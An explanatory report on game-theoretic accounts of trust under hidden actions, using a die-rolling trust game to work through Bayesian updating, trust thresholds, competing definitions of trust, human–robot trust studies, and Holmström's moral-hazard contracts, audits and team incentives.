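# Trust in games where one player's action is hidden

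## What does a player not know when it must trust another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It treats trust as an expectation. One party, the trustor (A), must decide whether to rely on another, the trustee (B), before knowing what B will do, and B may gain by letting A down. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001), a survey of economic work on trust, takes "A trusts B" to mean that A expects B not to exploit a vulnerability that A has created by acting. EconPort's *Trust*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, includes two examples of trustors: a person who pays a stranger in an online auction, and a firm that raises a worker's wage in the hope of more effort.

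Player A's trust in player B is usually defined as the probability A assigns to B doing what A relies on B to do. There are other definitions, but this one is enough to set up the games. Trust differs from trusting behaviour, which is the act of relying on B, and from trustworthiness, which is B's actual tendency to do what A relies on. For example, people rely on a plumber they hardly trust when their kitchen is flooding, and they turn away strangers who would have been honest.

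### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. A strategy specifies a player's choice at every point where they might have to move, including points that play may never reach. AGSM's *Strategic Game Theory*, a teaching glossary, defines payoffs as including everything about the game that matters to the player, with an average weighted by probability where chance affects the ending. A sum of money is therefore a player's payoff only if they care about nothing but their own money. Economists use "selfish" as a technical term for such a player, and the standard results about trust mostly assume that B is selfish.

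A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' given strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the combination is a Nash equilibrium. No player can then do better by changing only their own strategy, but the equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players.

The binary trust game, which the economist David Kreps introduced in 1990, has an equilibrium that is bad for both players. A first chooses whether to trust B. If A declines, the game ends. If A trusts B, B then either honours the trust or abuses it. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, labels the payoffs with letters from the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does). If A declines, both players get P. If B honours the trust, both get R, the reward, which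 is higher than P. If B abuses it, B gets T, the temptation payoff, which is higher still, and A gets S, the sucker's payoff, which is the lowest of the four.

Because B moves after A, the natural way to solve the game is backward induction. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define this technique in *Game Theory* as finding the best choice at the last move, taking it as given, and working back move by move to the beginning. If A trusts, B chooses between R and T. T is larger, so a selfish B abuses that trust. A can predict this, so A is choosing between S from trusting and P from declining, and declines. Both players get P, although both could have had R.

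James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, calls Kreps's game a one-sided variation of the prisoner's dilemma. Only B is tempted to betray the other player. A would gladly trust a B who was going to honour the trust, and stays out only because it expects B to betray it.

In the other standard design, the investment game, a player can choose how much to trust another. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised it for the laboratory in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Under the rules in EconPort's *Investment Game*, both players start with $10. A sends B any part of it, or none, and the experimenter triples whatever A sends. B then returns any amount, or none. If A sends the full $10, A holds nothing and B holds $40, and any return of more than $10 but less than $30 leaves both better off than when they started. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023)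 replaces the tripling with a general multiplier K and has B return a fraction α of the multiplied sum. A gains whenever α times K is more than 1, so with tripling B has to return more than a third of the tripled sum.

Backward induction gives the same prediction as before. A selfish B keeps everything it receives, so A sends nothing. In the original experiment, however, 30 of 32 first movers sent something, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Berg and colleagues had each pair play once and kept everyone's decisions anonymous, so that reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment could not explain any money that A sent.

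### The example game

In both of these games A finds out what B did. If A sends $5 and gets $2 back, A knows that B kept $13 of the $15. In many real relationships, one person can't tell so clearly what the other did. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) introduced a trust game in which A never learns B's choice. Its numbers are convenient for worked calculations, so this report calls it the example game.

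A chooses In or Out. If A chooses In, B decides whether to roll a six-sided die, and A's money then depends on B's decision and the die. A roll of two to six is a success, and a one is a failure.

| A's choice | B's choice | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | (none needed) | $5 | $5 |
| In | Don't Roll | $0 | $14 |
| In | Roll | $12 with probability 5/6, $0 with probability 1/6 (average $10) | $10 |

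The amounts come from an employment example. A is an employer who pays B a wage of $14 for a project that brings in at least $14. Effort costs B $4 and has a five-in-six chance of adding $12 in revenue, which is $10 on average. If B makes the effort, A can expect 14 + 10 − 14 = $10 and B keeps 14 − 4 = $10. If B makes no effort, A gets 14 − 14 = $0 and B keeps the full $14.

If both players are selfish and risk-neutral (they value a gamble at its average payoff), the solution is Out and Don't Roll. By backward induction, B would choose Don't Roll because $14 is better than $10, and A, foreseeing this, chooses Out because $5 is better than nothing. No other combination is a Nash equilibrium. From In and Roll, B would switch to Don't Roll and gain $4. From In and Don't Roll, A would switch to Out and get $5 instead of nothing. From Out and Roll, A would switch to In, which is worth $10 on average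 instead of $5. In equilibrium the pair receive $10 in total, half the $20 they would average with In and Roll.

That argument does not depend on the die. B would be just as tempted if A could watch, because A has no later move and cannot withhold the wage or warn the next employer. Secrecy removes the remedies that people would use outside the laboratory. A contract that paid B only for rolling would require someone to establish whether B had rolled. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, part of an economics textbook, defines the problem of hidden actions, or moral hazard, as one in which a principal and an agent have conflicting interests over something the agent does, and the principal cannot observe it or cannot prove it to a court.

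The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game kept B's action hidden, because A could receive nothing even when B chose Roll. Paying A a flat $10 for Roll would have kept the averages the same, but a payment of zero would then have revealed that B had not chosen Roll. After collecting the decisions, they rolled a die for every B, including those who had chosen not to roll, so that nobody in the room could tell who had abused A's trust. They never told A which choice B had made.

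### Type, action and intention

A family hiring a childminder does not know whether the person is conscientious, though the childminder presumably does. Game theorists use the term "B's type" for a lasting fact like this, which was true before A and B met and which B knows but A does not. Hidden types cause adverse selection. For example, an insurer who cannot tell the healthy from the sick has to offer both the same price, and the sick are more eager to buy.

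An employer may know a worker's character well and still not know how hard he worked last Tuesday. The unknown is a past action, which the employer can only infer from results that also depend on luck.

A player may also not know what another intends to do. Suppose it is Thursday, and a friend has said that he will help with a house move on Saturday. He has not acted yet, so there is no past action to discover, and his character may be thoroughly familiar. But the person moving doesn't know whether he currently plans to turn up, and he could still change his mind on Friday night. The nearest thing to an intention in the formal theory is a strategy, which is distinct from a type. According to *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, players in an ordinary simultaneous game need beliefs about one another's strategies, while players in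 a Bayesian game, where types are hidden, need beliefs about both strategies and types.

In the example game, what A doesn't know changes during play. When A chooses between In and Out, A doesn't know what B intends to do, which depends partly on B's type. Once the money arrives, A doesn't know what B did.

The standard theory gives intention rather little to do on its own, since it derives a player's plan from the player's type and the payoffs. If A is certain that B is selfish, A also knows what B intends, and there is nothing left to trust or distrust. So a probability of rolling somewhere between zero and one has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is doubt about B's type. The model in James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* has both a hidden type and a hidden action, and it shows how one feeds the other. A worker agrees to supply effort a* but can get away with a smaller amount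 a. Effort costs the worker V(a). Falling short costs a further H × (a* − a), where H measures how much this particular worker minds breaking his word. When the employer does not monitor him, he keeps the bargain if

H ≥ [V(a*) − V(a)] / (a* − a),

that is, if H is at least as large as the effort cost he would save per unit of shirking. The employer knows how H varies across the pool of workers but not the H of the one who was hired. The probability of honest work is therefore the share of the pool above the line.

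In the example game, the corresponding threshold is $4, the amount B gains by not rolling. A person who would feel at least $4 worse for abusing A's trust will roll. If 60 per cent of the people A might meet are like that, and A knows it, A's trust in a stranger from that group is 0.6.

### What a bad outcome proves

Say that A goes in with that belief and receives nothing. Did B cheat, or did the die come up one?

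Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* illustrates it with a player who receives the offer of a gift from somebody who may be a friend or an enemy. The revised probability of a friend is the probability that the other is a friend and makes the offer, divided by the total probability of an offer from either. In the example game the "friend" is a B who rolled and the "offer" is a payment of zero:

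P(Roll | 0) = (0.6 × 1/6) / (0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

In a hundred such pairs, sixty Bs roll and forty do not. The forty who do not roll all leave A with nothing, and so do, on average, ten of the sixty who roll. Ten of the fifty As who receive nothing therefore had an honest partner. A zero is fairly strong evidence of abuse but not proof, and an A who treated every zero as a betrayal would be wrong one time in five. Punishing every zero would also punish one in six of the Bs who rolled.

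How far the belief should fall depends on where it started. If p is A's trust before the outcome, the formula reduces to p / (6 − 5p). An A who began at 0.9 ends at 0.6 after a zero, and so still believes that B probably rolled. Bad luck remains the more likely explanation whenever A's initial trust is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Two observers who started with different beliefs can therefore see the same zero and reasonably disagree about what happened. The size of the fall also depends on how often rolling fails. If rolling succeeded only half the time, the original A would go from 0.6 to about 0.43 rather than to 0.2, because an honest partner would produce a zero more often.

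Good news works differently. Only a roll can produce $12, so a payment of $12 settles the matter whatever A believed before.

Game theorists build this kind of revision into the definition of equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs at every point where somebody has to choose. Each choice must be the best one given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If A was certain that B would not roll, but went in anyway and received $12, the rule does not apply, because A gave that payment a prior probability of zero and the formula yields 0/0, which is undefined. The definition in the Ohio State notes allows any belief at such a point. That is clearly too permissive here, since $12 can only come from a roll. Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter concept in 1982, sequential equilibrium,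 which is also set out in lecture notes from MIT. It allows only beliefs that are the limit of those A would reach if every choice had some small positive probability. If Roll has a probability of one in a million, for example, Bayes' rule applies again and gives Roll a probability of 1 after a payment of $12. The result is still 1 however small the initial probability becomes.

The 0.2 is the probability that B rolled in the round just played. Whether it also applies to the same B's next action depends on where the 0.6 came from. If 0.6 was the share of people whose dislike of cheating outweighs $4, then A has also learned about B's type and should expect this B to roll in another round with probability 0.2. If instead everyone is alike and each B decides anew every round, rolling with probability 0.6, then a zero still lowers the probability for the past round to 0.2, but A should expect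 B to roll in the next round with probability 0.6.

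## What do game theorists mean by trust?

The best-known statement of the view that trust is a probability comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988). He defines trust as a particular level of the subjective probability that one person assigns to another performing a particular action. The first person forms this probability before being able to monitor the action, or regardless of whether monitoring will ever be possible, and the action must affect what the first person does. Lahno (2004) quotes the definition in full in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*.

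The example game closely fits Gambetta's definition. A chooses In or Out without knowing whether B will roll, and if A is then paid zero, A still can't tell whether B rolled. Distrust is a low number on the same scale as trust. An onlooker who shares A's estimate of the chance that B will roll doesn't trust B in Gambetta's sense, because the estimate doesn't affect anything the onlooker does.

The economist Partha Dasgupta, writing in the same collection, stressed that what people can expect of B depends on B's incentives as well as B's character. James quotes his remark that, given the "right" incentives, people can rely on even a trustworthy person to be untrustworthy. Suppose abusing A's trust would make B feel as bad as losing $6. In the example game B rolls, because not rolling gains only $4. If Don't Roll paid $20, not rolling would gain $10, and B would stop rolling. A should then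 trust B less, even though B's character hasn't changed.

### The trust threshold

How high does the probability have to be before A should rely on B? Let G be what A gains if B honours the trust and L what A loses if B abuses it, both compared with declining. If p is the probability that B honours it, relying on B is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

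The left-hand side is the odds that B will honour the trust, and the right-hand side is the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, L / (L + G). In the example game, A gives up $5 by going In. A then averages $10 if B rolls (a gain of $5) and gets nothing if B doesn't (a loss of $5). The threshold is therefore 0.5, and A should go In when p is above it.

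Lahno derives the same condition from an online auction. Adam has to send Berta the money for a first edition of Hume's *Treatise* before she posts the book. Lahno sets the value of not paying at 0, of a completed exchange at 1, and of losing the money at a negative number a. Adam should pay if p, the probability that Berta posts the book, is above a / (a − 1). If losing the money would be four times as bad as getting the book would be good, a is −4 and p must be above 0.8.

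On this view, trusting someone means betting on what they will do. The sociologist James Coleman developed the idea in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, illustrate it with Q, who organises a protest group under a repressive government and is deciding whether to invite Ron. A new member would help, but an informer could send her to prison. If prison would be 99 times as bad for her as another member would be good, she needs to be more than 99 per cent sure that Ron is not an informer before she invites him.

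The threshold depends on the stakes and on A's attitude to risk, so players with the same expectation can behave differently. The table changes one feature of the example game at a time. In the last row, A is cautious and values an amount of money at its square root, so $12 is worth about 3.46 units and $5 about 2.24.

| Version of the game | A's possible loss | A's possible gain | Trust threshold |
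|---|---|---|---|
| Original, risk-neutral A | $5 | $5 | 0.5 |
| Out pays A $1 | $1 | $9 | 0.1 |
| Out pays A $7 | $7 | $3 | 0.7 |
| Original, cautious A | 2.24 units | 0.65 units | 0.77 |

An A whose trust is only 0.2 goes In when Out pays $1, just as the owner of the flooded kitchen lets in a plumber they doubt. An A whose trust is 0.6 chooses Out when it pays $7. In the original game, two As who put the chance of Roll at 0.6 will choose differently if one is risk-neutral and the other is cautious. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, also allow for people who refuse any bet whose worst outcome is bad enough, however unlikely that outcome is.

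Stakes can change p as well as the threshold. In an example from Arai (2009), *Defining Trust Using Expected Utility Theory*, a lender may trust somebody with $1,000 but not with $100,000. This may be partly because the larger sum is more tempting. Nickel and Vaesen make a similar point about Q's recruits, who risk prison and so need unusual courage to do what she expects of them. They also consider a more contentious idea from the theory of knowledge, that the same evidence can justify a belief when the stakes are low but not when they are high. This idea isn't needed to explain why the trust threshold rises with the possible loss, since that happens even when A's belief stays the same.

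### Acts and willingness

The psychologist Morton Deutsch defined trust in 1962 as behaviour. In Arai's summary, A trusts B by acting in a way that increases A's vulnerability to B, when A does not control B's behaviour and would lose more if B abused that vulnerability than A would gain if B did not. Parents who hire a babysitter so they can go to the cinema fit the definition, because they would lose more if their child came to harm than they gain from seeing the film.

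By Deutsch's definition, a risk-neutral A who chooses In just misses showing trust, because A stands to lose $5 and gain $5, and Deutsch requires the loss to be larger. If Out paid one cent more, the same choice would be trust. It would also be trust if the cautious A made it, because the loss is more than three times the gain when measured in that player's units. Deutsch's condition amounts to requiring a threshold above 0.5, and it is hard to see why trust should begin there. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the restriction arbitrary. They argue that riskier decisions need more trust, but that small everyday decisions need some too.

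Arai objects to defining trust as behaviour. People can trust the judges of their country without considering going to court, and A can tell a third person that B is trustworthy without becoming more vulnerable to B. An experimenter who sees A choose In therefore needs to know something about A's attitude to risk before inferring that p was above 0.5.

In 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a definition of trust that falls between expectation and act. To them, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation that the other will do something important to the trustor. This willingness does not depend on whether the trustor can monitor or control the other, which separates trust from supervision. In the example game, one could measure A's willingness by the largest Out payment that A would turn down to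 go In. With p at 0.6, a risk-neutral A would turn down anything up to $6, because In is worth 0.6 × $10. The cautious A has the same expectation but would turn down only up to $3, and so is half as willing by this measure.

Even the expectation is less simple when B can honour trust in part, as in the investment game or when a borrower repays half a loan. Arai proposes two measures for such cases, both scaled from 0, when A is sure of the worst behaviour, to 1, when A is sure of the best. One uses A's expected utility, and the other uses the certain sum that A would value as much as the uncertain repayment. Suppose A lends $100, has no other money, and thinks full and half repayment equally likely. For a risk-neutral A, both measures give 0.75. For the cautious A, the utility measure gives 0.85 and the money measure 0.73. Caution therefore raises one measure of trust and lowers the other,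 even though A's beliefs about B are unchanged. That seems a good reason to keep beliefs separate from tastes.

### Is a calculated risk trust?

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that "calculative trust" is a contradiction in terms. If A acts after weighing the odds and payoffs, A is taking a risk, and calling it trust adds nothing. Williamson reserved the word for relations between family, friends and lovers, which calculation would damage.

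He has a point about the choice between In and Out. Once A has a value for p, the payoffs and A's attitude to risk determine the choice, and a theorist could delete the word "trust" from the analysis without changing the answer. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that the word is redundant if trust is nothing more than subjective probability, but they reply that a probability has to be based on something. They imagine an anxious father who asks his son about the young man his daughter is out with. The father asks about the young man's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault or the colour of his car. A probability alone cannot explain why some facts bear on the risk and others don't. In the example game, the 0.6 came from a theory about how many people dislike cheating enough to give up at least $4 to avoid it.

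If A goes In, A may end up with nothing either because B didn't roll or because the die came up one. Only the risk from B involves trust. The distinction affects behaviour, since people are often less willing to run a risk of betrayal than an equal risk from chance.

James raises a different difficulty, which he calls the trust paradox. Suppose somebody could see B's choice and fined B $5 for not rolling. B would then get $9 for Don't Roll and $10 for Roll, so a selfish B would roll. A's expectation that B will roll is now as high as it can be, so on Gambetta's definition A trusts B completely. But A is no longer vulnerable to B, and many people would deny that this is trust. James distinguishes trusting out of prudence, when B has an incentive to behave well, from trusting out of hope, when B has an incentive to behave badly and A relies on B anyway. He suggests that economists could stop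 using the word "trust" for reliance secured by incentives, though they would still have to explain why people rely on others without such incentives. Alternatively, they could keep the word and study why people find it in their interest to trust while they remain vulnerable.

Some evidence suggests that exposure to exploitation matters. James cites an experiment by Parks and Hulbert (1995) in which people who scored high on trust cooperated more than people who scored low when others could exploit them, but the two groups cooperated at the same rate when that risk was removed.

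Still, the paradox is sharpest when A knows exactly what B's incentives are. Lahno points out that conscience, courts and reputation all work unreliably, and that other people mostly can't see how these affect a particular person. If A goes In when the probability that B will roll is 0.6, A has calculated the risk but still faces a 40% chance that B won't roll, so the choice is neither safe prudence nor groundless hope. Most of the interesting cases are probably like this, and when the probability is exactly 1, it matters little whether we call A's attitude trust.

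### What one probability hides

Castelfranchi and Falcone also complain that a single probability merges B's competence with B's willingness. In the example game B needs no skill to roll, so p measures willingness alone. If p is 0.6, A's chance of getting the $12 is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. In a variant where B is certain to roll but the project succeeds only half the time, A's chance is also 0.5, so a risk-neutral A values In at $6 in both games. But a bonus for B could help only in the original game, where B may be unwilling to roll, and better equipment could help only in the variant, where B's project often fails. After a payment of zero, A's belief that B rolled drops from 0.6 to 0.2 in the original game and stays at 1 in the variant.

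Their own model multiplies A's confidence in B's opportunity, ability and willingness. It splits willingness into whether B intends to do the thing and whether B will persist in that intention. When the friend says he will help with the house move, the person moving might be 80 per cent sure that he means it and 75 per cent sure that, if he does, he won't change his mind. Her confidence in his willingness is then 60 per cent. A perfectly honest statement of his present intention would settle only the first figure.

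Separating the factors in Castelfranchi and Falcone's product is useful, but it is a weak argument against treating trust as a probability. The factors behave like probabilities, and Castelfranchi and Falcone assume they are independent, which is doubtful when willing people also practise more and so become more competent. A game theorist can keep the factors separate by giving B a type with several parts and reporting a probability for each.

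Lahno's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns games in which no action is hidden. Two scientists can each share their findings or hold them back. If both share, each gets 3. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one shares, that one gets −1 and the other gets 2. Neither gains by holding back when the other shares, since 3 is better than 2, and each knows this about the other. Both sharing is therefore an equilibrium. Both holding back is also an equilibrium, because a scientist who expects the other to hold back does better with 0 than with −1.

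Here too, sharing is the better choice if the other scientist's probability of sharing is above a threshold, which is 0.5. But the game does not determine that probability. A should share if B is likely to share, and B is likely to share only if B thinks A is likely to, and so on without end. Lahno argues that the two scientists won't necessarily choose the outcome that is best for both, because holding back has the better worst case. The slightest doubt about the other's confidence is therefore a reason to hold back, and each knows that the other can see this.

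He thinks people escape the regress through a shared norm about what the situation calls for and a feeling that the norm binds them to one another. He grants that once a norm is in place, information about it is enough to justify the expectation, but he insists that some people must follow the norm for its own sake, or there would be no norm to know about. Someone who defines trust as an expectation can accept nearly all of this. The scientists still act on a probability, and the objection shows that payoffs and rationality are sometimes not enough to produce one. The difficulty doesn't arise in the example game, which has a single equilibrium when the players are selfish.

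### Trust in robots

Researchers on human–robot interaction have mostly studied trust as an attitude with many parts, such as confidence in a machine's ability, while game theorists have studied single decisions. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, tried to write a definition that a robot could compute. They began with Mayer's definition and replaced vulnerability with risk, which has a formula, and willingness with belief. They defined trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act to reduce a risk the trustor has taken.

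They kept the payoff tables of game theory but dropped the assumptions that players know the game in advance and pursue their own interest rationally. On their account, a situation calls for trust when four conditions hold: (1) A's payoff from relying on B depends on B; (2) A's payoff from declining does not; (3) A prefers honoured trust to declining, and declining to abused trust; and (4) A believes with sufficiently high probability that B will honour the trust. The example game meets the first three conditions because A gets $10 if B honours the trust, $5 if A declines and $0 if B abuses the trust. The trust threshold specifies how high the probability in the fourth condition must be. None of the conditions involves B's payoffs, so a machine with no interests can still be a trustee.

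Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions by asking 128 people to read short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out, and to judge whether a character's choice indicated trust. Readers agreed with the conditions in 93 per cent of responses to stories that met them, but in only 66 per cent of responses to stories that did not, so people count some choices as trust that the definition excludes.

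Without equilibrium reasoning, a robot has to learn p from experience. In one demonstration, Wagner used Halloween costumes to imitate occupations such as doctor and firefighter, and a robot learned to predict people's preferences from the uniform. The framework then multiplies the probability of abuse by the loss and compares the result with A's aversion to risk. The loss is the difference between A's payoffs when trust is honoured and when it is abused, which is $10 in the example game. With p at 0.6, the risk is 0.4 × $10 = $4, whether Out pays $1 or $7. The formula leaves out what A would get by declining, unless the figure for risk aversion includes it.

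That omission matters in one of the team's experiments. People had to leave a simulated maze, with a $1 bonus for speed, and a robot offered to guide them. After it guided them poorly, many said they no longer trusted it but followed it again because they thought a bad guide was better than none. In another version, the experimenters described the maze as an emergency that a simulated character might not survive. A single failure then cut following by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the bonus version, and what people did roughly matched the trust they reported.

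*Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) drops game theorists' usual requirement that B be tempted to abuse A's trust. A self-driving car, for example, gains nothing by crashing, and its manufacturer loses a good deal. The paper also adds regret and satisfaction, so that A's payoff from declining can depend on what B would have done. In its example, a driver gets 50 from relying on a car that works and −100 from relying on one that fails. Driving manually is worth −50 if the car would have worked and 30 if it would have failed. The driver does better by relying on the car if the probability that it works is above 130/230, or about 0.57. If driving manually were always worth 0, that threshold would be 0.67, so the prospect of regret makes the driver more willing to rely on the car in this example.

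Razin and Feigh then calculate a "trust index" from A's payoffs, adapting one by the psychologist John Gottman. If declining gives A a fixed payoff, the index equals one minus the trust threshold. It is 0.5 in the example game whether A thinks B is honest or knows that B cheats, because the calculation doesn't use A's beliefs about B. The index measures how favourable the bet is, though it may well help to predict who relies on whom, as their experiments suggest.

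### Reliance without goodwill

People can have expectations about a stranger, a company or a car. An expectation can be combined with the stakes to reach a decision, and revised with Bayes' rule. But Gambetta's definition is so broad that Lahno's burglar, who counts on the local policeman's incompetence, trusts the policeman. The philosopher Annette Baier would say that the burglar merely relies on him, because trust is reliance on another's goodwill. Richard Holton, also a philosopher, distinguishes the two by how people react when things go wrong, since they feel betrayed when their trust in a person fails but not when a machine does. The political scientist Russell Hardin replies that the distinction is blurred, or else makes little difference to how people interact. That seems right for A's choice in a single round. Whether A expects B to roll out of decency or by mistake, having misread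 the instructions, A should make the same choice if the probability is the same. In the next round A's choice should depend on the reason, because B will have had time to reread the instructions.

Lahno also describes someone who still believes in a friend accused of a crime, after seeing the same evidence that convinces everybody else. Hardin replies that the believer has private information from years of acquaintance. The arithmetic of the example game partly supports him. An A who initially puts the probability of Roll at 0.95 still puts it at 0.76 after receiving nothing, and needs no special attitude to do so. But some people's trust leads them to give the evidence itself less weight than it deserves. Although their resulting belief can be expressed as a probability, that probability doesn't explain how they came to hold it.

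## Can incentives and checks do the work of trust?

A can make B more likely to roll by changing what B gains from rolling, even if A learns nothing about B's character. Since A can't see whether B rolled, B's pay has to depend on the money that comes in. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gave the standard account of such contracts.

In his model, a principal (A) hires an agent (B), whose effort, together with luck, produces a sum of money. Before B acts, they agree on a rule that fixes B's share of every possible sum. A looks for the best rule that meets two constraints. Under the participation constraint, B must expect to do at least as well from the contract as from B's best alternative. Under the incentive constraint, the effort A wants must be the effort B would choose under the rule. A flat wage can meet the participation constraint, but it can't make a selfish B do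 anything unpleasant, because B gets the same wage either way. B's pay therefore has to vary with the outcome.

### A bonus in the example game

Suppose both players are selfish and risk-neutral, and B gets a bonus b whenever A receives $12. Not rolling still gives B $14. Rolling gives B $10 plus a five-in-six chance of the bonus, so B is willing to roll if

10 + (5/6) × b ≥ 14,

which means that b must be at least $4.80. (At exactly $4.80 B is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that B then does what A wants.) The bonus costs A $4 on average, leaving $6, which is better than the $5 from Out. A therefore goes In, B rolls, and the pair average $20 between them instead of $10.

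B now averages $14, which is $9 more than B would get if A chose Out. If A could also set B's basic wage, A could cut it by $9 and B would still accept the job and roll. A fine of $4.80, paid by B to A after every zero, would work too, because B would then average $9.20 whether or not B rolled. The incentive depends on the gap between B's pay after a success and after a failure, while the level of pay determines how A and B divide the gains.

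Somebody has to verify that A received $12 and make A pay, though nobody has to verify that B rolled. If only A sees the money, A can claim that the project failed and save $4.80, so B has to trust A.

A knows that the contract makes B roll, so A knows that a zero was bad luck, yet A still withholds the bonus. If A paid it after a zero, B would get the bonus whatever the result and would stop rolling. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) called it surprising that the best contract rewards and punishes as if A were inferring B's effort from the result, even though A already knows it.

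### What it costs to make B bear risk

If B is risk-neutral, A could go further and rent B the whole project, for example for a fixed $10, with B keeping all the revenue. B then averages $10 from rolling and gets $4 from not rolling, while A receives the same rent either way. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that A gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a contract like this already solves the problem.

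Most people want compensation for bearing risk. If B values net earnings at their square root, as the cautious A did earlier, the bonus has to rise from $4.80 to $4.88, which raises its average cost from $4 to $4.07. The increase is small because rolling usually succeeds. If the project instead paid A $20 half the time, which gives the same average, the bonus would have to be $8.67 and would cost A $4.34 on average.

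The loss can be much larger when B can choose any level of effort. In Holmström's 1979 paper, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the owner can observe his effort, she pays him a fixed sum for working at a set level. If she can observe only the running time, he puts in half as much effort under the best contract, and Holmström's measure of their joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

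For contracts that pay B a fixed sum plus a share α of the output, the 2016 lecture gives a formula for the best share:

α = 1 / (1 + r × σ² × k).

Here r measures B's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the result, and k is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. B should receive all of each extra dollar if luck plays no part, and half if the product of the three terms is 1. Incentives are therefore weakest when results are the least reliable evidence of effort, which is also when A most needs another reason to rely on B.

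### Which evidence should affect B's pay

Suppose a witness in the next room may have heard a die rattle. Holmström's informativeness principle implies that basing B's pay partly on the witness's report is valuable if and only if the report tells A something about B's action that the outcome doesn't. A payment of $12 is possible only if B rolled, so the report then adds nothing. After a payment of zero, A can't tell whether B rolled, so the report is useful even if the witness's hearing is poor.

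In burglary insurance, for example, suppose that locking the door affects the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The best policy then has a deductible, which the customer pays after any burglary, and a risk-neutral insurer covers the rest, however large. The customer's share doesn't depend on the size of the loss because, unlike the burglary itself, the size isn't evidence about whether he locked the door. Similarly, the repairman should earn more if a part he doesn't control caused the breakdown than if a part he does control caused it.

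*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* quotes a textbook's judgement that the informativeness principle is one of the few general results in the field. But the principle assumes that a signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it doesn't give the signal's value. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied an agent who must produce a project and report honestly when it is ready. In their model, whether a measure belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the conflict between the two parties is.

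### An audit and a penalty

An audit gives A evidence about the action itself. Suppose a B who doesn't roll has probability q of being caught and paying a penalty F, and a B who rolls is never accused. Not rolling is then worth 14 − q × F to B on average, so B rolls if F is at least 4/q. The penalty must be at least $4 if the audit always catches abuse, $40 if it catches one abuse in ten, and $400 if it catches one in a hundred.

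| Arrangement | Minimum size | A's average | B's average | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus after $12 | $4.80 | $6 | $14 | What A received |
| Fine after $0, paid to A | $4.80 | $10.80 | $9.20 | What A received |
| Free audit with a penalty | 4/q | $10 | $10 | Whether B rolled |

The audit requires proof of whether B rolled, which the example game hides. It looks cheap for A because B rolls and nobody pays the penalty unless the audit makes a mistake. If the audit accuses an honest B with probability f, the penalty has to be at least 4/(q − f). With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, that is $10, and a B who always rolls loses an average of $1 a round to false accusations.

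A can save money by auditing only after a bad result, an arrangement Holmström discusses. If a perfectly accurate audit costs $3, auditing every round leaves A with $7 on average, while auditing only after a zero leaves A with $9.50. Auditing only zeros deters B just as well, because not rolling always produces a zero. But if A is sure that the threat worked, A has no reason to spend the $3 when a zero arrives. If B foresees this, B won't roll. A therefore needs to commit to the audit in advance, for example by prepaying an auditor who must investigate every zero.

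Holmström notes that an arbitrarily small chance of an accurate check is enough if A can impose high penalties, but that B's wealth limits what A can take. If B has only the $14 from the game, A can't take more than that, so q must be at least 4/14, or about 29 per cent. If B has no money, no fine will work.

### Getting the result without the work

A bonus for $12 is safe in the example game because B can produce $12 only by rolling. In most jobs there are other ways to make the numbers look good. Holmström's lecture describes how the American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch managers demanding sales targets and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

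Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled jobs with several tasks, only some of which A can measure. Suppose a salesperson divides her time between selling and looking after the firm's reputation. Because reputation is harder to measure than sales, a strong sales bonus draws her time away from it. If the tasks compete directly for her time, both are essential, and the firm can't measure reputation at all, the best contract offers no bonus for either. The firm pays a fixed salary and relies on her willingness to do some work without a bonus. The more of the job A can't measure, the smaller the bonus A should offer for the rest, which is a large part of why incentives can't replace trust in general.

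### Shared results

Suppose several people contribute to one project and outsiders can see only the total. Working costs each person $4 and adds $10 to the total, which the members split equally. In a team of two, a member who works gets back $5 of that $10 and so gains $1. In a team of three, a member who works gets back only $3.33, which is less than the $4 cost, so nobody works. All three end up with nothing, although each would have gained $6 if everyone had worked.

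Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when people can adjust their effort by small amounts, no division of the whole output among the members, equal or unequal, gets everyone to work as much as they should. This is true even in a team of two. Every dollar of extra output that goes to one member is a dollar the others don't get, so they can't all receive the full benefit of their own work.

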